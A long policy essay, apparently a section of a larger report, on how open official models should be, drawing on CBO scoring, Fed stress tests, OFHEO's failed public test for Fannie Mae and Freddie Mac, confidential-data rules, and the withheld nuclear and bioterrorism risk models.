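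Published code would make the search much faster. An aide could try thousands of versions in an afternoon, and no CBO analyst would see a string of suspiciously similar requests. But the bill's opponents could run the same code and publish the cost in the second decade. Closed code also doesn't stop people who can afford a substitute. Levin complained in 2014 that well-funded groups already had models that could predict CBO's scores.

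### The revision to Medicare's drug spending

In February 2026, CBO raised its ten-year projection of Medicare spending by $1 trillion, including $600 billion for Part D. The House Budget Committee (2026) published a letter in which three Republican chairmen asked CBO to explain the change. CBO had classified the change as technical, meaning it came from neither a new law nor a new economic forecast. According to CRFB, CBO has since put the Part D increase at $700 billion through 2035. CRFB itself calculates $650 billion.

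In a July 2026 reply to the chairmen, CBO acknowledged that it now expects the 2022 law's main drug provisions to increase deficits from 2022 to 2031. In September 2022, it had expected them to reduce deficits by $129 billion. That total came from savings of $96 billion from negotiating drug prices and $63 billion from rebates on drugs whose prices rise faster than inflation, less $30 billion for a redesign of the Part D benefit. The savings have been smaller than CBO estimated, and the redesign has cost much more because people have used more drugs than expected.

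Under the redesign, a patient in 2026 pays at most $2,100 a year, a limit she reaches after about $6,550 worth of drugs. Any further drugs are free to her, so she has no financial reason to choose a cheaper one. Her insurer now pays 60 percent of the cost of those further drugs, up from 15 percent before the law. Experts expected insurers to respond by steering patients toward cheaper drugs and holding down costs.

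Insurers instead raised their bids, the amounts they say they need to cover enrollees, which help determine what the government pays them. In October 2024, CBO reported that plan costs had risen 42 percent for 2025, compared with the 26 percent it had projected. It concluded that it had probably underestimated the cost of the redesign, and expected the difference to add $10 billion to $20 billion to federal spending that year. For 2026, CBO assumed that costs per enrollee would rise 5 percent, while insurers anticipated 35 percent in their bids, according to The Federalist (2025).

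With open code, a researcher could have used CBO's model in 2022 to see what unexpectedly high bids would cost the government, but she could also have worked this out from the text of the law with a calculator. Premiums used to cover 25.5 percent of the program's costs, so the government paid about $75 of every unexpected $100. Because of the 6 percent limit on premium growth, it now pays almost the full $100. Either method would have shown that the redesign could cost far more than $30 billion if bids were 20 percent higher.

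She would still have needed a reason to expect higher bids, and she couldn't have found one in CBO's code. Estimates for earlier proposals of a similar redesign had ranged from a saving of $50 billion to a cost of $30 billion. CRFB thinks other estimators were wrong along with CBO, and suggests that the old charges had done more than anyone realized to make patients choose cheaper drugs. CBO had the code and still publicly asked researchers why the bids had risen, The Federalist reported. The insurers' own actuaries were best placed to predict the bids, but they had no commercial reason to share their plans.

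Insurers may also have been responding to another public rule, the $35 limit on annual premium increases that came with the Biden administration's temporary subsidies. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, CBO suggested that the subsidies may have left insurers "less constrained in submitting bids with higher costs". An insurer that knows the government will absorb a premium increase has less reason to avoid one, even if it has never seen CBO's model.

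The House Budget Committee's *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React After CBO Confirms Democrats’ Drug Pricing* (2026) blames the 2022 law for a $700 billion increase in deficits. CRFB's breakdown doesn't support that figure. CBO attributed $550 billion of the increase to higher bids and called the redesign the leading driver of those bids, but inflation and new obesity drugs also raised costs. CRFB roughly estimates that the redesign will cost $200 billion to $300 billion through 2031. CBO scored the provision at $30 billion, so its error is still very large by that estimate.

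### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models closed

Bank supervisors have much more experience than CBO with people who might exploit a model. Each year the Federal Reserve tests how banks with at least $100 billion in assets would fare in a hypothetical recession. Its models estimate each bank's income and losses, and the Fed uses them to help set how much capital the bank must have. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Banks usually want less of it, so they have a strong interest in the models.

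For years the Fed described these models but withheld the full details. It feared that banks would use the details to buy assets whose losses the models underestimated, which would improve the banks' results without making them safer. If many banks bought the same assets, they could get into trouble together. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models and stop assessing their own risks.

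Banks objected that they had to meet requirements they could neither predict nor check. In December 2024 the Fed promised more openness, saying it did so "in an effort to avoid litigation" (quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). She expects disclosure to make the tests fairer and more effective and to strengthen market discipline (Hintze, 2026, *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’*).

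In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish nearly everything an outsider would need to understand the models, including their equations, variables and coefficients, each model's limitations, and the alternatives the staff considered, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). It would publish these every year and invite comments. The Fed also proposed changes to the models. One would address how strongly a bank's projected revenue depends on its recent performance, which can give an unusually good or bad year too much weight.

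The Fed had adopted only part of this plan by February 2026. It took comments on the recession scenarios for the 2026 test and then issued final versions. But it kept most of the 2025 models for that test while it waited for comments on the new ones (Federal Reserve, 2026). It also voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Inviting comments may improve the new models, but it has already delayed their use by a year.

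The comments may also be lopsided. A bank that finds an error overstating its losses will probably report it, because fixing the error would lower its capital requirement. If an error understates its losses, the bank saves money by staying silent. Suppose a model overstates one loss by $1 billion and understates another by the same amount, so that the total is right by luck. If the bank reports only the overstatement and the Fed fixes it, the total will be $1 billion too low, even though the bank's comment was accurate.

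The banks' comments are still worth considering, because banks know their loans better than anyone else. But the Fed also needs comments from people who would benefit from a stricter test, such as a bank's creditors, or who have no stake in the result, such as academics.

### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had tried a fully published stress test before the 2008 financial crisis. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that together owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages by mid-2008. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail that anyone with the data could apply it.

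OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999, "The model can't be a black box." The agency printed the model's equations and parameters in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule took effect in 2002, after almost a decade of work. Three prominent economists, one of whom later directed CBO, concluded that a company meeting the standard would have an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

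The companies passed the test every quarter, including the one that ended on June 30, 2008. That September the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) investigated what had gone wrong, concentrating on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO's model estimated the chance that a loan would default from characteristics such as its age, its size relative to the house's value, and the likelihood that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. The test then used a ten-year scenario in which house prices eventually fell and interest rates changed sharply to calculate how much capital the companies would need to survive.

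OFHEO had estimated the parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them, even as they became less accurate. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had financed more than 90 percent of a house was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16.

Frame and colleagues ran the published model on a large commercial dataset of the companies' loans. To separate errors in the model from errors in predicting the economy, they gave it the actual house prices and interest rates. It still predicted that only about 0.5 percent of the loans would default over two years, when the real rate was about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008. When they re-estimated the model every quarter, using only the data available at the time, its errors after 2006 fell by about half.

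They then reran the stress test with three versions of the model, keeping OFHEO's imaginary scenario. The law already required the companies to hold at least $4.50 of capital for every $1,000 of mortgages they guaranteed, so the test would have mattered only if it produced a higher figure.

| Model | When the test first required more than $4.50 | Estimated loss per $1,000 when the government took over |
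|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's published model | Third quarter of 2008 | $5.10 |
| The same model, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | $17 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables such as credit scores and local unemployment | Near the end of 2007 | $37 |

The published model therefore gave its first warning in the same quarter that the companies failed. Updating it would have given the regulator about nine more months, which would have been useful but hardly enough to rebuild the capital of two enormous companies in a falling market.

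OFHEO's scenario caused part of the delay. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for two and a half years and then fall to 11 percent below their peak, whereas national prices fell 18 percent. With the real path of prices and the most detailed model, the test would have found a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. The test also left out loans the companies would make in the future. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have counted them.

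### How much harm came from disclosure

The study is often useful to opponents of disclosure, because OFHEO's test was fully public and failed completely. But the largest harm that Frame and colleagues measured in the model came from leaving its parameters unchanged. OFHEO could have re-estimated them and published the new values every quarter, which would have made the forecasts much better and kept the model just as open.

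Disclosure could still have done harm by letting the companies choose loans whose risk the model understated. They had the opportunity because OFHEO's model had no variable for credit scores, so two otherwise identical loans required the same capital even if one borrower had a much worse record of paying debts. In a 2013 draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, the same three economists wrote that disclosure had "allowed the GSEs to successfully manage to the stress test". (The GSEs, or government-sponsored enterprises, are the two companies.) The 2015 version says more cautiously that OFHEO's approach would have allowed the companies to take on risks the models missed. Neither version tests whether the companies chose loans this way.

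Some evidence suggests that the companies didn't exploit the model on a large scale. The 10th-percentile credit score among new borrowers fell fairly modestly, from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. Adding credit scores and loan documentation to the updated model also did little to improve its forecasts. If the companies had bought many loans that looked safe only because the model ignored these things, adding them should have helped more. The companies also had little to gain from lowering the test's requirement further, because the separate legal minimum was already higher. For Freddie Mac, the test required less than 2 percent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while the minimum was between 3 and 4.5 percent. Gaming might have helped keep the test's requirement that low, but OFHEO's old parameters and mild scenario could have done so without it.

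Disclosure probably did more harm by making the model hard to change. Because the equations were part of a regulation, OFHEO had to publish a proposal and take comments before making any material change. The companies could use that process to resist changes that would cost them money. OFHEO did make technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so revision was possible, and the agency's political weakness may have mattered just as much as the procedure. The companies spent more than $170 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year.

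The case is also disappointing for people who expect outsiders to correct a public model. The equations were available for years, and a few outsiders did criticize the test. One Cato Institute article called for OFHEO to measure the companies' interest-rate risk more accurately, but the losses that sank the companies came mainly from borrowers who stopped paying. In 2002, Congress's auditors advised against including future loans in the test because the assumptions would be too speculative, although leaving those loans out was one of the test's main weaknesses.

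Outsiders also lacked the data to see that the model was becoming outdated. The companies didn't release individual loan records at the time, so Frame and colleagues needed a commercial substitute. Someone with only the published equations could check OFHEO's arithmetic but couldn't tell whether borrowers still behaved as they had in the 1980s.

### When outsiders correct a model and when they exploit it

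Outsiders are most likely to correct a model when they can soon compare its predictions with what happened. CBO's tariff model is a good candidate for correction because anyone can use Census Bureau trade data to check whether imports fell as much as it predicted. A score for a new benefit is much harder to check before Congress votes, because there are no claims to count yet. The Part D estimate was similarly hard to check until insurers submitted their first bids under the new rules.

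Someone also needs a reason to report an error that favors the people being scored. Congress has an advantage over bank supervision because a bill usually has opponents, who will publicize a hidden cost even if its sponsor won't. A bank's rivals may benefit from the same lenient error as the bank, and an AI developer scored on a published risk model could likewise gain from keeping quiet about a flaw. Opponents are less useful when both parties want a bill to pass, as they might with the hearing-care payment.

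The scorekeeper has to be able to fix a flaw once someone reports it. CBO can change a model without writing a regulation, so publishing its code would not by itself cause the problem OFHEO had. The Show Your Work Act would require CBO to publish updates but not to get them approved. Congress could still create the problem by adding a comment period before each update, or by requiring CBO to score every bill in a session with the same version of a model. Using the same version would treat rival bills alike, but drafters would also know how long they could rely on a flaw.

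Gaming becomes more attractive when a small change in the result has a large effect. If a committee has $200 million left in its allocation, a drafter who can lower the hearing-care score from $275 million to $199 million avoids a point of order, but gains little by lowering it only to $250 million. Publishing a range with the score would show members that it isn't precise to within a few million dollars, but under its rules Congress would still compare a single number with the limit.

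CBO would probably be safest publishing the model but letting analysts depart from it when a bill exploits a weakness. An analyst who noticed that the estimate still had only 60,000 people claiming the doubled hearing-care payment could raise the number and explain why. Levin's plan would let anyone calculate a bill's official score immediately, so it would allow such changes only if CBO could overrule the result. Drafters would then lose some of the certainty Levin wanted to give them, and outsiders would need to see the analyst's reasons to know whether she had treated other bills the same way.

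## How confidential data limits what a scorekeeper can release

An analyst can publish her reasons for raising a take-up rate, but the law may forbid her to publish the records behind the rest of the estimate. Suppose CBO released a table of veterans eligible for the hearing-care payment, by age and ship. One row might contain only one veteran, a 97-year-old from a particular carrier. Even though the table didn't name him, anyone who knew him would learn that he has hearing loss and gets no equivalent payment.

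Like JCT, CBO uses confidential tax information, along with Medicare and Medicaid claims and business secrets such as the rebates that drug manufacturers pay. In January 2026, CBO told the House Budget Committee that legal restrictions on such data prevent it from releasing some of its models and, in many cases, make full replication by outsiders impossible.

### The rules on tax, health and business data

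Section 6103 of the tax code governs who may see tax returns. *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) describes two ways the agency's staff can use them. JCT's chief of staff can designate CBO employees as agents, who may then inspect returns without identifying individual taxpayers. The section also lets CBO use tax information, but only in its long-term models of Social Security and Medicare. CBO said that a broader permission could help it answer Congress faster and in more depth.

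For most other restricted data, CBO signs an agreement with the agency that owns them. The agreement typically specifies which analysts may see the data and how they must store them, and sometimes which topics they may study. Some data must stay in a safe or on a computer that never connects to the internet. CBO's staff spend between 5 and 60 hours on each agreement, but getting it signed can take from less than a month to, in unusual cases, five years. CBO therefore uses restricted data more in long projects than in urgent ones.

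Analysts who combine Census Bureau surveys with tax records must follow both agencies' rules and can face penalties under both laws. An agency may also refuse a project for reasons that have little to do with the law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics rejected one because it had promised its survey respondents strict confidentiality and thought the research would present "an appearance issue".

The Budget Act of 1974 requires CBO to keep data as confidential as the agency that supplied them would, and CBO's staff face the same penalties for disclosing them as that agency's staff. The Act also gives the public a right of access to CBO's data. But the conference committee's explanation of the Act, reprinted in Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted (Contents)*, excludes national defense information, confidential business data, personnel and medical data, and anything that another law exempts from disclosure.

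In 2024, Congress made it easier for CBO to obtain data. Until then, agencies could refuse to hand over material if disclosing it would violate a law. The CBO Data Sharing Act (Congress, 2024) replaced this exception with a condition that CBO keep the data as confidential as the law requires the supplying agency to keep it. CBO can now obtain data "with or without written agreement". Before the change, one of the agreements that CBO needed for its work on Social Security had been under review for over a year, according to a fact sheet from House Budget Committee Democrats, *The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) Data Sharing Act*.

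A companion law lets agencies give CBO records about individuals without those individuals' consent, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 1549, the "Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act"* (2024). But President Biden (2024) signed the Data Sharing Act on the understanding that agencies could still negotiate written agreements.

Neither law gives outsiders new access. The laws could even make scores harder to replicate, because CBO may now base more of its estimates on better data that it can't share.

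### Recovering a secret input from public code

CBO told the committee that publishing the code for some models could expose confidential records even if it withheld the records themselves, because users could combine the code with projections CBO has already published and "reverse-engineer the values of inputs". If the law protects those inputs, CBO argues, it can't release the model either. This is its best argument for withholding code, but it gave the committee no example.

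An invented one shows how the method would work. Suppose a scorekeeper's public code calculates the revenue from a new tax with this formula:

*Revenue = 10 percent × tax base × 0.9*

The tax base is the value of sales before the tax, and the 0.9 allows for people buying less once the price rises. If the scorekeeper publishes an estimate of $360 million, anyone with the published code can divide that by 0.09 and find that the base is $4 billion. If only two firms sell the product, a firm with sales of $2.5 billion can then work out that its rival's sales were $1.5 billion.

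A second estimate would reveal more. Suppose the scorekeeper also publishes an estimate that a version exempting each firm's first $2 billion of sales would raise $45 million. By the same formula, taxable sales would be $500 million. The firms' sales add up to $4 billion, so one firm must have sold $2.5 billion and the other $1.5 billion. Even an outsider could now work out both firms' sales, though not which firm is which.

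An interactive tool that ran on the real records could leak even more, because a user could rerun it with any exemption she chose. CBO raised a related concern when two representatives asked about an AI platform, trained on its data and models, that would give congressional offices informal cost estimates. It said such a platform would need guardrails to keep sensitive data from getting out.

### When the calculation fails

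A firm would learn much less if many others paid the tax. If 200 firms made up the $4 billion base, the one with $2.5 billion in sales would learn only that the other 199 had sold $1.5 billion between them.

Withholding another number also makes the calculation less precise. Suppose the scorekeeper kept the 0.9 secret, and the firm could only guess that it was between 0.8 and 0.95. The firm could then only place its rival's sales between about $1.3 billion and $2 billion. But the assumption about buyers' behavior is often what critics most want to see, so keeping it secret would be a serious loss to them.

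Rounding also helps protect the rival's sales figure. If the scorekeeper rounded its estimate to the nearest $100 million and published $400 million, the rival's sales could be between about $1.4 billion and $2.5 billion. But Congress would be unlikely to accept rounding that coarse for a bill that has to fit within a committee's allocation.

An analyst's own adjustments can also make a score's inputs hard to recover. Suppose the model's result was $320 million and the analyst added $40 million for a reason she didn't publish. A firm that applied the formula to the $360 million total would overestimate its rival's sales by about $440 million. The same unpublished judgements make a score hard to replicate.

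CBO's argument is sound for some models but irrelevant to those that use only public data, such as its tariff model. CBO hasn't said which models it has in mind. The argument is plausible for drug rebates, because only a few manufacturers may sell the drugs that a bill affects. It is much weaker for taxes that many people pay. For instance, it gives JCT little reason to withhold its elasticities of taxable income, because a number that describes a whole group of taxpayers would rarely expose anyone's return unless a proposal affected only a handful of people.

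### What outsiders can check without the real records

When CBO may not disclose data, the version of the CBO Show Your Work Act now before Congress would require it to publish a list of all the variables, descriptive statistics for each one, the statute that forbids disclosure, and how to contact whoever has unrestricted access to the data. The statistics would include averages, standard deviations (which measure how widely the values are spread), the number of observations, and correlations between variables.

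Such statistics can reveal as much as the data. In the two-firm example, the average is $2 billion and the standard deviation is $500 million, so a reader can work out that the firms sold $2.5 billion and $1.5 billion. The Act would let CBO leave out statistics that violated the rule against disclosure. This exception is sensible, but outsiders would then learn least about the taxes that fall on a few firms.

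For larger groups, the statistics may be safe to publish but too crude for replication. Suppose five households have incomes of $50,000 and five have $150,000. The average is $100,000 and the standard deviation is $50,000. A second group, with nine households at about $83,300 and one at $250,000, has the same average and standard deviation. A 10 percent tax on income above $200,000 would raise nothing from the first group and $5,000 from the second.

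The clause also has two gaps. First, it makes an exception for data, but the Act's separate duty to publish every model has no exception for models that would reveal their inputs. CBO could therefore be required to publish a model under one law and forbidden to publish it under another. Second, CBO sometimes has to protect data because of an agreement rather than a statute, and the clause doesn't make clear what CBO should do when it has no statute to cite.

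Other remedies would let outsiders run the code. In *National Affairs* in 2018, Matt Jensen wanted scorekeepers to release enough information for outsiders to build a test dataset and run a model from beginning to end. Such a dataset has the right columns and formats but made-up values. Synthetic records also contain made-up values, but a statistical program generates them to resemble the real records. CMS's *Research, Statistics, Data & Systems*, an archived page from the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, lists synthetic Medicare claims among its public downloads.

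Suppose CBO has published the code for the hearing-care estimate, and the code counts each veteran's final year twice and treats 5,000 people as alive because their records have no date of death. Whether an outsider could find each mistake would depend on what else CBO gave her.

| In addition to the code | Could she find the double counting? | Could she find the 5,000 blank dates? | Could she reproduce CBO's count of survivors? |
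|---|---|---|---|
| Variable list and statistics | Yes, by reading the code | Perhaps, from the number of observations | No |
| Test records | Yes, by running the code | No, but she could see how the program treats a blank | No |
| Synthetic records | Yes | Only if the synthetic records include similar blanks | Approximately, at best |
| Tables with random noise added | Yes, by reading the code | Perhaps, if a table counts the blanks | Approximately |
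| The real records, in a secure facility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Synthetic records can mislead because they preserve only the patterns their makers chose to preserve. If the makers had matched veterans' ages to their hearing loss but not to the benefits they already receive, an outsider might get 85,000 eligible people where CBO got 100,000. She wouldn't know whether the difference came from the synthetic records or from a mistake by CBO. CBO could check by running her version of the program on the real records and telling her the result, but that would take staff time.

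Adding noise means changing published figures by small random amounts. If CBO added a random number between −20 and 20 to every count in the veterans' table, the count for the 97-year-old could be anything from −19 to 21, while a count of 30,000 would hardly change. The Census Bureau has adopted a formal version of this method, called differential privacy, for its 2020 census products. More noise protects people better but makes the data less accurate, and CBO expects the method to reduce the quality of the public data it relies on.

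Noise would work badly for the score itself, because a small random change could decide whether a bill exceeded its committee's allocation.

### Secure access to the real records

An outsider would need access to the same data to fully replicate a score that depends on restricted records. CBO suggested to the committee that Congress could help by making more information, such as tax data, available to independent sources.

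Researchers can already apply for some of the data that CBO uses. CMS's *Research Identifiable File Data Use Agreement Policies* allows outsiders to request health records that identify patients, if they sign an agreement. In February 2026, CBO released programs that work with such data, including one that summarizes spending on Medicare prescriptions and another that adds diagnoses to records from Medicare's private plans. A researcher who got suitable files from CMS could run these programs and compare her totals with CBO's, although she would need the same edition of the data.

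Other records stay in secure facilities, such as the Census Bureau's network, where researchers can analyze them but can't take them away. Researchers may use the bureau's restricted data only for statistical purposes, not for profit or to enforce laws, according to the National Science Foundation. That would probably rule out a consultant who wanted to help a client draft a bill with a lower score.

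The rules also limit what researchers can publish. The Health and Retirement Study, a University of Michigan survey of older Americans, links its responses to Medicare records. The study's *Accessing CMS Data* requires researchers who also request detailed geographic data to promise not to export statistics for areas smaller than a census division, which is a group of several states. They could still publish a check of a national estimate, but not a check of how a bill would affect Ohio.

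Demand for secure access is modest. A shared federal portal for confidential data received 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since it opened in December 2022, according to the *2025 SAP Annual Report* from NCSES, a statistical agency within the National Science Foundation. Not all of these applications were necessarily approved.

Access also takes time. CBO's analysts go through the same process as academics to use combined census and tax data, and in 2021 approval took at least four months for each project. An outsider facing the same wait couldn't replicate a score before a vote, though she could still check a model that CBO expected to use again.

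Wider access creates more opportunities for theft, and CBO is a target. A security breach at the agency became public in November 2025. The Data Foundation's *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident* argued that the government must match any expansion of data sharing with spending on cybersecurity. Secure facilities protect against theft better than sending copies to every researcher, because the records stay in one place.

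### An ombudsman or an auditor

Some critics of closed models want Congress to appoint a permanent ombudsman for CBO and JCT. The ombudsman would certify that the agencies withhold only data that the law protects, and make sure they publish the required descriptions and statistics. The ombudsman would also report to Congress on obstacles to openness and act as a go-between when someone inside or outside the agencies raises concerns about a model.

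Outsiders currently have to take CBO's word about which models would expose secret inputs, but an ombudsman could check. In the example of the two firms, she could do the division herself and confirm that the code would reveal a rival's sales. If she found instead that 200 firms of similar size paid the tax, she could refuse to certify the decision to withhold the code. Readers of an AI developer's redacted risk report also have difficulty knowing whether each redaction was necessary.

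But a certificate that CBO was right to keep the veterans' records secret wouldn't show that CBO had counted them correctly. The critics suggest that the ombudsman could eventually check important models and projections too. She would need technical staff and legal access to tax returns to do that. JCT might be able to give her access through its power to designate agents, but an ombudsman meant to check JCT shouldn't depend on its permission.

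The ombudsman remains a proposal, and the Show Your Work Act doesn't create one.

An external audit has more support in Congress. Brady of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation reports in *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers* that at a House Budget Committee hearing in September 2024, several members suggested targeted audits. Brady said the audits would look for ways to improve CBO's technology, software and modeling tools, and consider whether it had enough resources. They wouldn't criticize particular estimates. An audit like this might find that CBO needed a better way of testing its programs, but it wouldn't determine whether the hearing-care bill cost $275 million.

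Jodey Arrington, the committee's chairman, asked for an independent audit of CBO at the November 2025 hearing and complained that it had not had one in 50 years, apart from audits of its finances. Swagel replied, "I support that." He added that the details would matter and that it would take the right group to assess the things CBO does only because legislation requires them.

The House Budget Committee's published highlights of the hearing name no auditor and give no start date for the work. In the exchange they quote, neither man said whether an auditor would see restricted data. Without that access, an auditor could review how CBO tests and documents its code, but couldn't confirm that releasing a model CBO had withheld would expose anyone's records.

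## Official risk models withheld because they could help an attacker

The US government has models of how a reactor could melt down and of which germs terrorists might choose. It doesn't publish them in full, because they could help someone kill people, but it has let some outsiders check them. By contrast, if CBO released a confidential model by mistake, the most likely harm would be that someone's tax return or medical record became public.

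### The regulator's model of each nuclear plant

Nobody can measure the risk of a reactor accident directly, so plant owners calculate it with their own models. *Atomic Speedometers* (2015), a paper from NIRS, a group critical of nuclear power, compares these calculations to a car's speedometer and puts the speed limit at one chance in 10,000 of core damage per reactor per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the plants, makes its own estimates with Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. In 2015 it had 75 SPAR models covering all 99 operating reactors, according to its *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*.

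A SPAR model starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of outside electricity. An event tree lays out which safety systems then have to work, and a fault tree for each system shows which equipment failures and human errors could make it fail. The basic version adds up the frequencies of all the sequences of events that end in core damage, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains.

Suppose an invented plant loses outside power once every 50 years on average. It has two diesel generators, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing when needed. They share a fuel valve with a 0.1 percent chance of failing, which would stop them both. A steam-driven pump can still cool the core without electricity, but it fails 2 percent of the time. The chance of losing both generators is about 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.001, or 0.0035, so the model gives:

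*Core damage frequency = 0.02 × 0.0035 × 0.02 = 0.0000014 a year*

That is about once in 700,000 years. The same model can calculate how much the frequency would rise if a particular part were not working.

| Part | Chance of failing when needed | Increase in core damage frequency if it is out of action |
|---|---|---|
| One diesel generator | 5 percent | About 15 times |
| Steam-driven pump | 2 percent | 50 times |
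| Shared fuel valve | 0.1 percent | Nearly 290 times |

An inspector needs this ranking to decide which parts to check most closely, but a saboteur could use it to decide what to break, and the valve's low chance of failing by accident wouldn't matter to him. The real models also list the combinations of failures most likely to damage the core. Nobody could work out any of this from the total of 0.0000014 alone, so a regulator could publish a plant's overall risk much more safely than it could publish the model used to calculate it.

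The Commission treats the plant models as security-sensitive and doesn't release them. Its 2015 status report describes at length how staff check the models but gives no reason for keeping them secret. The obvious reason is that their contents could help an attacker.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes much more about its methods. The Idaho National Laboratory has reported on work by the Commission and an industry research institute to settle the technical questions that most affect both the Commission's results and those of plant owners. The Commission's *Improving Safety Through Risk Assessment* reports the general result that a total loss of AC power is the dominant starting event in most risk assessments. In 2025 the Commission presented a conference exhibit, *From Data to Decisions*, about the models and the software that runs them.

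The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also published a detailed study of a real plant, using data that an owner volunteered. It warns that the study describes the plant as it was in 2012 and that staff changed some of the information. Readers can therefore see how the analysis works on a realistic plant, but can't use it to work out the real plant's current risk.

### How plant owners can dispute a result

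The Commission mainly uses SPAR models to sort incidents and inspection findings by seriousness, so a high estimate can get an owner into trouble. Suppose inspectors find that the invented plant's fuel valve was stuck for three months. The model would estimate the added chance of core damage at about 1 in 10,000. The owner might argue that operators would have reopened the valve by hand half the time, which would halve the estimate.

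Before the Commission settles its rating of a serious finding, the plant's owner can make this argument in writing or at a meeting, and can appeal afterwards. The owner can also bring results from its own model, which usually represents the plant's systems in more detail than the regulator's.

The two sides also compare models when they have no dispute. When an owner volunteers its results, the Commission's staff check them against the SPAR model's core damage frequency, its most likely combinations of failures and its ranking of parts. A saboteur would want this information, but the owner already knows its own plant.

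In 2010 industry experts helped the Commission review two representative models, one for each of the two main types of US reactor, against a standard from two engineering societies. The reviewers considered the models' structure robust but suggested improvements, including to the documentation. The staff finished the high-priority improvements by August 2015.

Plant owners, like banks commenting on the Federal Reserve's stress tests, have little reason to report an error that understates their risk. People who worry about such errors have less access to the models. Public interest groups attended a two-day workshop on the models in July 2015, where they could discuss how the Commission estimates human error but couldn't check whether the model of a nearby plant had left out a valve.

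The Commission does report some of the gaps in the models' coverage. In 2015, only 22 of the 75 models included fires and external hazards such as earthquakes. Staff had made significant updates to six models that year, against a goal of 10 to 12.

Plant owners don't always get to comment either. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that owners would no longer formally review its analyses of incidents that posed less than a 1 in 10,000 risk of core damage. None of the incidents from fiscal year 2006 reached that level, so the staff issued those analyses after internal review alone and finished four months sooner than the year before.

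### The bioterrorism assessment and its reviewers

A 2004 presidential directive ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on defenses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in January 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with them. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, and a computer model combined these probabilities with estimates of how many people would die.

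DHS asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the work. The council set up a committee of outside scientists, including specialists in risk analysis and statistics. DHS had classified its report on the assessment as secret but later declassified portions for the committee to publish, according to Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Parnell chaired the committee, and the four coauthors were members.

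In an interim report in November 2006, after a two-day meeting with DHS, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete." In its final report in 2008, it recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee explained that it had received the full classified report only after finishing the interim one.

DHS (2008) disputed this in a rebuttal to a draft of the final report. According to its security records, it had sent copies to Parnell, another member and the Academies' headquarters on October 16, 2006. It also argued that the committee had known about most of the supposed flaws since its first meeting. Whoever is right about the dates, the committee criticized the assessment much less when it relied mainly on briefings.

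### What the committee found

The committee's most basic objection was that DHS had experts assign a fixed probability to each of the terrorists' choices, as an engineer would to an equipment failure. If the United States stockpiled a vaccine against one agent, terrorists might switch to another, but the model's probabilities would stay the same. The committee wanted DHS to calculate the terrorists' choices from their goals and the defenses they could see.

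DHS replied that its experts had already considered the terrorists' goals when they gave their estimates. It also doubted that terrorists could work out which attack would kill the most people when the government couldn't always do so with its own models. Two risk specialists who polled leading colleagues for DHS found that experts disagreed about the best approach. Publishing the model would not have settled this argument, because both sides already knew what DHS had done and disagreed about how to study terrorism.

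A second objection was easier to check. The model had to estimate how many attacks a group would carry out before someone stopped it. If each further attack succeeds with probability *p*, the expected total, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). DHS's report instead used this formula:

*Expected attacks = 1 + p ÷ (1 + p)²*

DHS's first formula can't be right, because it gives a total of 1.25 attacks when every attack succeeds, and the total should be infinite. DHS's contractor then changed the second plus sign to a minus, but that formula was also wrong. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the final report's technical chapter, compares both formulas with the correct one at a success rate of 90 percent. The correct formula gives 10 attacks, while DHS's first gives 1.25 and its second gives 91.

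DHS admitted the mistake but said it had no effect on the results, because the assessment reported each agent's risk as a share of the total. That is true if the error multiplies every agent's risk by the same factor. Suppose a single attack would cause 300 expected deaths with one agent and 100 with another, so the first agent accounts for 75 percent of the risk. If the success rate for repeat attacks were 90 percent with the first agent and 50 percent with the second, the first agent's share should rise to about 94 percent. With DHS's formula, it would stay at about 75 percent.

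The committee's outline of the model partly supports DHS, since it indicates that the chance of repeat attacks depended on how often a group struck and not directly on the agent it used. But groups that strike often might prefer different agents from those that strike rarely, and only someone with the secret probabilities could check how much of the error cancelled out.

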